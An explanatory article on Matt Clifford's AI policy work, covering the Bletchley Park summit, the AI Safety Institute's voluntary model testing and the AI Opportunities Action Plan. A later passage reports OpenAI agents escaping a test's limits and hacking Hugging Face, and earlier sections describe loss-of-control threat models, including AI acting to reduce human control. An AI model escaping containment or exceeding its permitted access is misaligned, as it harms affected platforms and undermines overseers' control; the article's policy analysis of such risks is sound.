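# Matt Clifford, the Bletchley Park AI summit and Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

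## Clifford's career and his public statements on AI risk

Matt Clifford is a British technology investor who has advised two prime ministers on artificial intelligence. He prepared the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for Rishi Sunak, a Conservative. He then wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, for Labour's Keir Starmer. Clifford grew up in Bradford, the son of a social worker and a teaching assistant, and began his career in professional services, as he told the BBC's *Going for Growth* (2026). He then founded Entrepreneur First with Alice Bentinck. The firm takes on individuals before they have a company, helps them find a co-founder and an idea, and invests in what they build. Clifford says those companies are now worth more than $16 billion.

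From February 2018 he also wrote a weekly newsletter, *Thoughts in Between*, on technology, politics and science, and later added a podcast of the same name. He cut back on both in July 2022, when the government made him the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. In *TiB 224*, Clifford told readers that the post was part-time and that he would keep running Entrepreneur First. He chaired ARIA until autumn 2026 and joined the AI company Anthropic that September. His work on AI inside government began in 2023, when he advised Sunak on setting up a team to study the most powerful models.

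### From the Taskforce to the AI Safety Institute

The team was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. Clifford led the design work, and Ian Hogarth joined from outside government as chair. It had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by 12 September 2023, when Hogarth gave evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose abilities nobody fully knows before they are built. In November 2023 the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

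*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the transcript of a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing on 8 November 2023, contains the fullest case for a public body. Emran Mian, a senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told MPs that companies rushing to market should not be left to evaluate their own models, and that the science of testing models was young enough to deserve public money. The institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and ministers had promised to maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. Its advisers included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research.

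Clifford, giving evidence beside Mian, added that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff. He thought this was responsible, but saw two limits to relying on such testing. A private company does not know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them, and OpenAI could take six months only because it had no serious rival at the time. AISI was therefore negotiating access to models before their release. It had not asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it wanted to test each model in the form the public would get.

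Mian would not call the institute fully operational that November. In 2026 Clifford told the BBC that both AISI and ARIA moved at least as fast as the best start-ups he had funded, but he was not an independent judge, since he had helped design AISI and chaired ARIA.

### The TalkTV interview

On 5 June 2023, while he was advising on the Taskforce, Clifford appeared on TalkTV's *First Edition*. A week earlier, executives and researchers including Geoffrey Hinton had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the Press Association's report of the interview, published by LBC as *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), Clifford distinguished that risk from nearer ones. He said the near-term risks were "actually pretty scary", because people could already use AI to create new recipes for bioweapons or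 to launch large cyberattacks. Existential risk, he said, was about what happens once humans create "a new species", an intelligence greater than their own. He wanted global regulation and said that nobody yet knew how to control these models.

In the interview, Clifford placed the claim that computers might surpass human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum". He himself said that the kind of models he expected in two years could create threats that might kill "many humans – not all humans", through biological or cyber weapons.

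Headline writers took up the second claim and sometimes blurred it with the first. LBC's headline was *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and ‘kill many humans’*. Verdict, a technology news site, wrote that society might have just two years to save the world. Clifford responded that the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET, the engineers' professional body. On Twitter he wrote that the risks were real and deserved urgent thought, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". His complaint is fair when applied to Verdict's version, but LBC's headline was close to what he had said.

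Reports also conflict on the chance he gave of AI wiping out humanity. Verdict reported that he put it at "zero". The Press Association quoted his whole answer as "I think it is not zero", and the same wording appears in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*. Verdict most likely dropped the "not", since it quoted only one word inside a paraphrase, while the news agency quoted a full sentence. "Not zero" also fits what he had written before he held any government post on AI. In *TiB 199*, in January 2022, he called the existential threat from superhuman AI "plausibly one of the most important problems facing the world in the coming decades". Still, someone who put the chance anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two could have given the same answer.

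### How the two-year forecast held up

The two years ended in June 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could by then turn an untrained person into a capable bioweapon maker. The trial did not test how much the same models would help a trained biologist, and a trial of this size could miss a modest effect.

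The result also exposes a weakness in the interview, because a model may be able to write a recipe without giving anyone the practical skill to carry it out. Clifford was more careful five months later, when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the risk from existing models was "relatively low", and that it was an open question whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from end to end.

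Clifford's warning about cyberattacks was more accurate, though early. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026). Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than older ones, but not novel, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. The large-scale attacks therefore came more than a year after his date, and were less severe than the threat to many lives he had described. Because Clifford said only that models *could* create such threats, a lack of attacks would not refute him outright. But neither piece of evidence shows the lethal capability he expected by 2025.

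### Misuse and loss of control

Clifford explained his views more fully at the November 2023 hearing, held the week after the summit and two days before his government post ended. He divided AI safety into two problems. The first, misuse, concerns what powerful models can do, who has access to them and how far to restrict that access. The second, loss of control, concerns whether a system does what its user intends, and it grows as people hand more of the economy and society over to AI. The two problems need different remedies, because restricting access doesn't stop a system from going wrong when an honest user runs it, and a perfectly obedient model would still be useful to a terrorist.

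Clifford linked the urgency to rising investment in AI models. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to have received 10 to 100 times that investment. He said that more investment reliably made models more capable, but that even the developers could not predict which abilities the models would gain.

Clifford was already worried about control of AI in April 2019, when he recommended in *Issue #59* an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The essay describes two catastrophes that don't involve a robot uprising. In one, machine learning pursues goals that are easy to measure at the expense of those people care about, until humans can no longer steer society. In the other, society comes to depend on these systems and grows steadily more fragile, then fails suddenly. In February 2022, Clifford wrote in *TiB 200* about InstructGPT,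 a model that OpenAI had tuned by having people rank its answers. He welcomed the better answers but said that they did not solve alignment, the problem of making an AI act on human intentions and values. He thought people would want formal verification for very powerful systems, meaning a proof that a model will or will not produce certain outcomes, and he called that "a much harder task".

At the hearing he also rejected the split between short-term and long-term risks, saying that twelve months is a long time in AI. When the chair, Greg Clark, asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was. He described a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the person asking was working class. Later in the session, though, he called the question of whether this counted as safety "semantics" and listed it among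 those that governments had not settled.

Clark argued that if present harms are safety risks, someone must have the power to deal with them, and he doubted that the government had checked whether its regulators did. Clifford answered that, outside general-purpose models, AI mostly makes familiar harms bigger, and that regulators might need more skills and staff but not new powers. Clark replied that this was worth checking rather than assuming. He had the stronger argument on this point, since Mian could not say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers it needed against deepfakes.

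At the hearing, Clifford said he did not expect human-level AI across all domains in the next year or two. But he said that "very intelligent people" in the field thought it entirely possible within the decade, and that governments should prepare for it. He set aside whether such a machine would be conscious, on the grounds that a person killed by a robot would hardly care.

He has kept to this view while talking more about economic growth. At a Bradford event in autumn 2025 he cited METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length was then two hours and doubling every seven months, and he projected that it would reach about a working month by the next general election. Highfield's *How Britain can harness the AI revolution* also records his warning that AI with autonomy and access to sensitive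 information can act against its operator's interests. In January 2026 he and the former minister Rory Stewart interviewed Bengio for The Rest Is Politics' *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026).

### Testing at the model layer

Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP on the committee, raised the standard business objection with Clifford that if safety checks are expensive, only the largest companies will be able to afford them. He agreed that this was "a huge risk" and said it was the reason to test at the model layer. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so small firms build their products on models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If the developer and the state test the model, the small firm doesn't need to repeat the work. Clifford thought this answered the charge of regulatory capture, in which big companies shape rules to keep rivals out, because the burden fell on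 the big companies. He contrasted this approach with the EU's AI Act, which he thought tried to foresee every harm "right down to the two-person SME".

A technical difficulty with the scheme is that a model can change after it passes its tests. The issue came up when another MP, Stephen Metcalfe, asked whether models learn from their users. Clifford said that ChatGPT did not carry what it learned in one session into the next, but that developers were making it easier to fine-tune models, which means training them further on specialised data. He said governments should test a model in every form the public will be able to use: through the chat window if that is all users get, with fine-tuning if the developer allows it, and with full access to the model if anyone can download it.

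Downloadable models are the hardest case because no one can recall them. In early 2024, in ChinaTalk's *AI Policy + China Competition*, Clifford said that the two camps in the open-source debate talk past each other because they fear different things. Openness helps if the danger is a hidden flaw that outside users might catch, but not if it is a capable model in the wrong hands. By the Bradford event he was backing open-source AI as a way to counter the concentration of power in a few companies. The cheap open models in the cyber agency's account show the risk of that approach, and testing them before release protects people only if a dangerous result can stop the release.

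When people asked why an investor was stressing safety over innovation, Clifford answered that "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI", meaning that people will not take up a technology they distrust. He offered no evidence for this, and his later remarks both support and undermine it. In Bradford he blamed slow uptake in government partly on "understandable paranoia about what might go wrong". But in 2026 he told the BBC that ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users. Those people had started using it before anyone had settled whether it was safe.

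### AI makers and AI takers

The last unresolved question he gave MPs concerned what he "very crudely" called AI takers and AI makers. Only companies in the United States, London and China could then afford to train the largest models. He asked what that meant for the global south, and whether this concentration was right if the models proved as powerful as their makers claimed.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Clifford favoured giving Britain a small national reserve of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, for start-ups, academics and strategic priorities. He was not persuaded by the fear that allies might cut Britain off from their cloud services, and said that if they did, the country would probably have "bigger problems". By April 2026 he was making almost the opposite argument. He told the BBC that Britain could buy the use of AI models on the open market most of the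 time, "right up until you can't", and would then badly wish it had its own data centres.

He now calls the aim AI sovereignty, by which he means having enough important AI companies in Britain to give the country a seat in international negotiations, something to bargain with, and tax revenue to cushion people whose work AI disrupts. He thinks self-sufficiency is impossible. He fears that without such companies, the gains could go abroad while the disruption happens at home. Yet in the same interview he said that most of the benefit of a general-purpose technology goes to those who adopt it, and that building railways had mattered far more than inventing the steam engine. On this view, a country can prosper largely by adopting AI developed elsewhere, provided it does so quickly and keeps some AI companies of its own.

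## The Bletchley Park summit: preparation, agreements and critics

Sunak promised in June 2023 that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety that year. On 10 August the government appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black to prepare it. Black had been Britain's chief negotiator at the G7 and G20 and a deputy national security adviser. Clifford came from business, which was rare for such a diplomatic post, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the overall British approach, according to his Oxford Martin School staff profile, *Henry de Zoete*.

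They had little time. On the day of the appointment, the law firm Akin Gump pointed out in its *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) that the summit had no fixed date or guest list. It was also unclear what the summit should produce and whether civil society groups and China would take part. Formal talks with countries and companies began in the week of 4 September, about eight weeks before the opening. Clifford later told MPs that he had arrived in the department ten weeks before the hearing.

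That same week the UK government published five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for countries to keep working together on those risks
- safety measures that individual organisations should take
- topics for joint research, including how to test models and set standards
- examples of how safe AI could do good around the world

None of the five objectives required a country to pass a law or a company to accept a binding limit, so the summit could meet them all with statements and plans.

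### The two papers

The government published two papers in the week before the summit. One of them, *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, sorts the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It describes two ways people could lose control. They might hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until taking them back costs too much. Or an AI system might act to reduce human control, which would require both the disposition to do so and the ability to defeat countermeasures. Officials called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and acknowledged that many experts thought it very unlikely. They were also cautious about biological weapons, because no study had yet tested whether a chatbot helped more than a web search.

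Two points in the paper raise difficulties for the summit's approach. Users often discovered abilities that pre-release tests had missed, and better prompts, better tools and fine-tuning could cheaply add more. The paper also describes how competition can push companies to spend too little on safety, because a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. This is an argument for binding rules for every developer, but the summit relied on voluntary promises.

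The second paper, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), came out on 27 October and set out practices for AI companies in nine areas. In September, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan had asked the leading companies to publish their own safety policies, and they did so on the day the paper came out. The *Emerging processes* page that collects the policies lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, includes only six, omitting Inflection.

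The most demanding of the nine areas was "responsible capability scaling". A company was to state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would tell if it found them, and how dangerous a model would have to be before it slowed or paused work. The policies also had to cover:

- testing models, including by having people try to break them
- sharing information with governments and users
- protecting model weights from theft
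- letting outsiders report flaws
- labelling AI-generated material
- research on AI risks
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- checking training data

Fifteen researchers then marked six of the policies against the paper's 42 practices, giving two points for a practice clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues put Anthropic first with 82% in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy, and no company met the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case. The scores cover the companies' written policies and don't measure whether the companies followed them.

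Some safety researchers thought the government had asked for too little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, found most of the requests reasonable but criticised the lack of any demand for independent risk assessments. MIRI judged in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that no company's policy was close to adequate.

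### China and the two-day structure

Sunak's invitation to China was the most contested part of the guest list. His predecessor Liz Truss wrote to him before the summit asking him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, shared the concern about Chinese surveillance but defended the invitation. He argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that global rules would mean little without Beijing's signature, and that leaving China out would not slow its AI development. Martin was not wholly detached, since Black held a fellowship at the same school.

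Clifford gave a similar defence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit. He said that China was by most measures the second power in AI, and that getting it to the table was "a huge step forward". But he and his colleagues had decided early on not to include it in everything. On the first day all 28 countries discussed the risks at round tables with companies, academics and civil society groups. On the second day Donelan chaired a meeting on a scientific report with ministers from all 28 countries, including China, while Sunak chaired a separate session for "like-minded" governments and nine companies on testing.

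Some press reports suggested that China had refused to sign up to the testing. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP who thought the invitation to China was sensible, asked Clifford what the disagreement was. Clifford said there was none, because the government had never intended China to join that session. He said the testing was intrusive and touched on national security, so it needed countries with shared values and a history of security co-operation. He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West and Western ones had none in China, so each side could deal with its own companies.

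The security argument is strong, because Britain could not sensibly show China how it tests whether models can help with cyberattacks. The argument about separate markets is weaker. It applies to chatbots that companies run on their own servers, but anyone can download an openly released model, whichever country it comes from. Bell pointed out that the market could change. Clifford replied that China already controlled its companies more strictly than any Western country did, though he admitted that this was partly censorship and that he was no expert on it. He hoped the two sides' standards would converge but thought they were unlikely ever to share a testing regime.

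### What the countries and companies agreed

All 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models, plus some narrower systems that could do harm. It recognises the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies, which could differ by country. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether the declaration was binding, Clifford said that it was a communiqué, not a treaty, and created no formal obligations. Its value was that it got the United States and China to describe the danger in the same words.

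The countries also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Clifford compared it loosely to the work of the UN's climate panel. Each country would nominate experts, mostly academics and without large commercial interests, and a small secretariat would draft the report. It would contain no new research and no recommendations. Bell worried that anything 28 countries had to agree on would be immediately out of date, and Clifford said this was why the next summit would come after six months rather than twelve. Bengio's group kept to that timetable. It published an interim report in May 2024, a full one in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

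Clifford called the testing agreement a landmark, and its wording matters because politicians have since accused companies of breaking it. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested models "developed within their countries", before and after release.

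Clifford told Butler that the companies had agreed in this statement to give access for testing before release. But in the published text, no company promises to hand over a model. The promise appears instead in a written statement to MPs a week later, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which the government welcomed the companies' commitments to allow such testing. Neither document sets a deadline, a minimum testing period or a penalty for refusing, and neither lets a government stop a release. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

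AISI was then negotiating separate contracts with three leading companies to set the detailed terms. Under the contracts, the companies would not record the institute's questions or use them to train later models, so that testing could not teach a model about the attacks the tests were meant to prevent. AISI did not ask for the models' weights, as Clifford had explained.

### The testing record since 2023

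The first results were modest. In spring 2024 AISI reported that it had tested one frontier model before release and described "real engagement" from the leading companies. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were less satisfied. Their 2024 report, summarised in Rowe's *MPs on AI*, found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused and publish the company's reasons.

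A clear case came in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. That August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter complaining that the company had not published details of the model's safety testing when it was released. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, which relays a report in Time, says Google DeepMind stated that it had shared the model with AISI, but it had not done so before release. The company did give the institute early access to its successor, Gemini 3. Asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give "a running commentary". His January 2026 answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited commercial and security sensitivities. Without a list of which models AISI has tested and when, outsiders cannot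 tell how well the companies have kept their word.

AISI's standing nonetheless grew. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share anything. Voluntary testing has worked when a developer wanted a second opinion, but not with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose developer chose to release the model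 first.

An accident in July 2026 brought the question back to Parliament. Several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements, and how confident it was in the developers' own tests.

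In November another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British policy, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. In October the government had announced some changes to the law and new plans for responding to AI incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). But Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing in December, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone.

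Reynolds has a point, since most frontier developers are American and could release their models in Britain late or not at all. But Britain's dependence on them also weakens the voluntary system, because AISI can't risk offending the companies whose models it needs. Sunak's government could have dealt with this in 2023. At the November hearing, Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP, asked why the new legislative programme did not include the AI bill the committee had recommended. Mian, the DSIT official, replied that ministers had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. Yet he had earlier told the committee that the real gap was in frontier safety, where the government was building up expertise. The government funded and staffed that work without creating a legal right to examine models.

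### The critics and the replies

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023 calling the summit a missed opportunity. They argued that it shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, gave big technology companies too much influence, and focused on remote dangers while people were already losing jobs or facing biased decisions because of AI.

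Officials defended the summit's scope by saying that other forums already dealt with those harms. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) points to existing international work and to Britain's own plans for regulation, which the summit was meant to complement. Mian told MPs that the supposed contest between present and future risks had been "massively oversold". He said that several kinds of civil society groups had attended and that companies also worked on bias. Clifford added that, contrary to reports, AISI had presented on bias at the summit.

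These replies show that the subject came up, but not that it affected the results. Only governments and companies took part in the second-day session on testing. The agreement it produced covers "significant societal harms" in general terms, but Clifford described its purpose as testing for the most extreme risks. The critics were right that the summit's most practical outcome offered little to someone rejected for a job by an algorithm.

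It is harder to judge whether the narrow focus was a mistake. Martin thought it could be. In his own field, he wrote, governments had put great effort into preventing a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and paid less attention to the faulty software that let criminals steal data every day. The comparison is a fair warning about neglected harms. But the escape of OpenAI's agents was an early, limited case of the loss of control that many people in 2023 considered fanciful. Britain was better prepared to study it because it had started building a testing institute three years earlier.

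Critics also suspected regulatory capture, which Martin named as one of three challenges for later summits. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government was struck by Sunak's deference when he interviewed Elon Musk after the summit. Gill noted that the prime minister had not challenged Musk's predictions and had sought his approval for inviting China (*Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, 2023).

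Clifford answered that the burden of testing fell on the big companies. This addresses the charge that the agreement would shut out start-ups, but not the worry that big companies had too much say over the terms. Those companies did get terms they could abandon without legal penalty.

Even so, Gill judged the results at the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks earlier. Martin thought both agreements lacked detail but were much better than no agreement, which he saw as the real alternative. Clifford said that in the summer he would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda.

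### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Bell asked Clifford whether the next summits, in South Korea and France, would also be about safety. Clifford said that this was up to the hosts, but that they had accepted the idea "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit".

South Korea largely kept to that. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Britain co-hosted, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that built on Bletchley, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China was not among the signatories. At the summit, Google and other companies also made the safety commitments that the 60 lawmakers later accused Google of breaking. Countries set up an international network of AI safety institutes that year. AISI leads or co-leads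 many of the network's activities and was its only well-resourced member in late 2025, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and the public benefits of AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement. The British government complained that the statement did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on development and wider access to AI.

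## The AI Opportunities Action Plan: recommendations, critics and delivery

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and within days the new government asked Clifford to write a plan for AI. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, said commissioning it was one of his first acts in office. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) came out on 13 January 2025 and contains 50 recommendations in three parts. The first part covers the computing power, data, skilled people and regulation that AI development needs. The second covers using AI in public services and business, and the third covers building British companies at the frontier of AI.

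In 2023 Clifford had asked MPs what it meant for the world to divide into AI makers and AI takers. He now argued that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". Training the frontier models of 2024 had taken 10,000 times more computing power than training those of 2019, and he thought a similar rise was likely by 2029. If progress continued at that rate, he argued, AI would dominate economic performance and national security, and the countries that built it would decide what values it reflected. If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from investing in infrastructure and skills. He called this an "asymmetric bet", because doing too little seemed much riskier than doing too much.

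The third part of the plan is riskier than the first two because it depends more on continued AI progress. Trained engineers would remain useful if progress slowed, but a stake in a failed AI company would be worth nothing. Clifford accepted that risk because he did not expect the market alone to fund a challenger to the leading companies in the next two or three years. He wanted the state to act more like Japan's industry ministry or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s.

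### What ministers accepted and what they count as done

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) marks 47 of the 50 recommendations "Agree". Ministers partly agreed to recommendation 13, on a licensed data set of British media, and to 21, on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. For 24, on copyright, they wrote only that they had launched a consultation. The UK government (2025) slightly overstated this in a press release on the day of publication, which said that Starmer was agreeing to take forward all 50.

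The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reported that ministers had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". These commitments were the government's own, and some were weaker than Clifford's recommendations and could be met without building or buying anything. He asked for a service to spread successful pilots across the public sector (39), and DSIT promised to "scope the development" of one. He also asked for national AI tenders (40), and DSIT promised to scope options.

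The update doesn't define "met" or list the other 12 actions, but links to an online dashboard for the detail. It names three large jobs still to do: building data centres in the designated Growth Zones, using the Sovereign AI Unit's money, and expanding AI tools in public services nationwide. It does not mention copyright reform or the law on frontier AI that ministers had promised.

### Compute

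Clifford's first recommendation was a long-term plan for AI infrastructure with a ten-year investment commitment. The second was to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, by "at least 20x by 2030". The third was to appoint programme directors who could give large amounts of compute to a few important projects, because he thought dividing it among many would achieve little. He also called for work on the security and sustainability of data centres (recommendation 5) and for compute partnerships with allies (recommendation 6).

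The Action Plan does not give a baseline for the twentyfold increase. In July 2025, the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) put the resource's capacity at 21 AI exaflops. One exaflop is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations per second. From that baseline, the target is 21 × 20 = 420 exaflops by 2030.

The baseline matters because capacity had just jumped, from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: infographic* (2026). Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, opened in July 2025. Twenty times the 2024 figure would have been only 40 exaflops, and Britain would have been halfway there within months. Ministers set a much harder target by choosing the 2025 figure, which requires 210 times the capacity of 2024.

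Even so, 420 exaflops may not be enough for Britain to keep up. Clifford assumes in his footnotes that compute requirements grow fourfold each year, or about 1,000-fold over five years. A twentyfold rise over the same period is only about 1.8-fold a year. He wrote that Britain had to "run to stand still", but on his assumption it would fall behind at this pace. The cost is more manageable. He expected each pound spent on AI chips in 2030 to buy eight times as much computing, so twenty times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much at those prices. The government has set aside over £1 billion.

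techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* criticises the target on behalf of the technology industry. The trade body thought that the government's plans for the resource did not rest on a proper understanding of the country's needs, and complained that Clifford had not mentioned the exascale programme, a large public supercomputer project that the government had paused. The second complaint is wrong. Clifford left non-AI supercomputing out of his review but urged ministers to settle the exascale question as soon as possible, and they later committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027. The first complaint is fairer, since Clifford published a multiple without saying what it multiplied.

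### AI Growth Zones

Private companies were to build most of the new capacity. Under recommendation 4, the government would create AI Growth Zones, areas with easier planning approval and better access to power. Clifford suggested that former industrial towns and coastal Scotland might benefit. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority is based, as the first zone. They wanted a private partner to build a data centre there that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 500.

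By January 2026 the UK government had designated five AI Growth Zones: Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, the North East of England and Lanarkshire. It credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. In August the Cabinet Office linked £300 million of investment in the Lanarkshire zone to a new Scottish base for the computer maker Dell, and expected the zone to support more than 3,400 jobs (*Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026).

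At least one of the headline figures was an estimate of investment that no company had committed. When ministers announced the North East zone in September 2025, they said it could attract up to £20 billion. In response to a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, DSIT said the figure was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, adds that ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the zone existed. EuropeanPowell advised on Spotlight's research, so this is not independent confirmation. The January update does not break down the £28.2 billion, so it is unclear how much of it companies have promised.

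Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) is mainly about whom the government consulted. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental organisations and two community groups, both after deciding to put a zone in the group's area. Germany, Canada and Ireland all held national consultations on their data centre strategies, but the UK government did not. Some imbalance is natural because companies build the data centres, and a count of meetings can't show whose advice ministers followed, but neither point explains why ministers met no environmental organisations.

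Those groups would have had questions about energy and water. Clifford's recommendation on sustainability doesn't mention water. Ministers set up an AI Energy Council with the power and technology industries and say they are placing zones near renewable power, but one of their two examples, a set of small modular reactors in North Wales, is nuclear. Spotlight found that the government's Sustainability Working Group had met once in 17 months and that ministers had published no national assessment of the zones' environmental effects. Without one, nobody outside government can check whether the siting policy is enough.

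Spotlight wants a pause on new zones and data centres until strict criteria are in place. Ministers have instead considered a "covenant" that could force data centres to invest in the communities around them (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*). That would address the complaint that residents bear the burdens while others profit, but it would not address their lack of say beforehand.

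### Data and copyright

Recommendations 7 to 13 concern data for training AI. Clifford wanted the planned National Data Library to identify at least five valuable public data sets, collect new data where Britain is strong, and offer researchers data and compute together. The government gave the library over £100 million and, with the Wellcome foundation, committed up to £600 million to a single secure service for health data. Ministers had only partly accepted the proposal for a licensed British media data set, but a version now exists. Twelve institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum, are piloting a marketplace for digitised cultural material.

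Recommendation 24, on text and data mining, caused far more trouble. Text and data mining means copying large bodies of work so that software can analyse them or learn from them. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) describes a British exception that covers only non-commercial research. EU law also lets commercial developers mine works unless the owner opts out. Clifford wanted British rules "at least as competitive as the EU", and argued that uncertainty was holding back AI and the creative industries.

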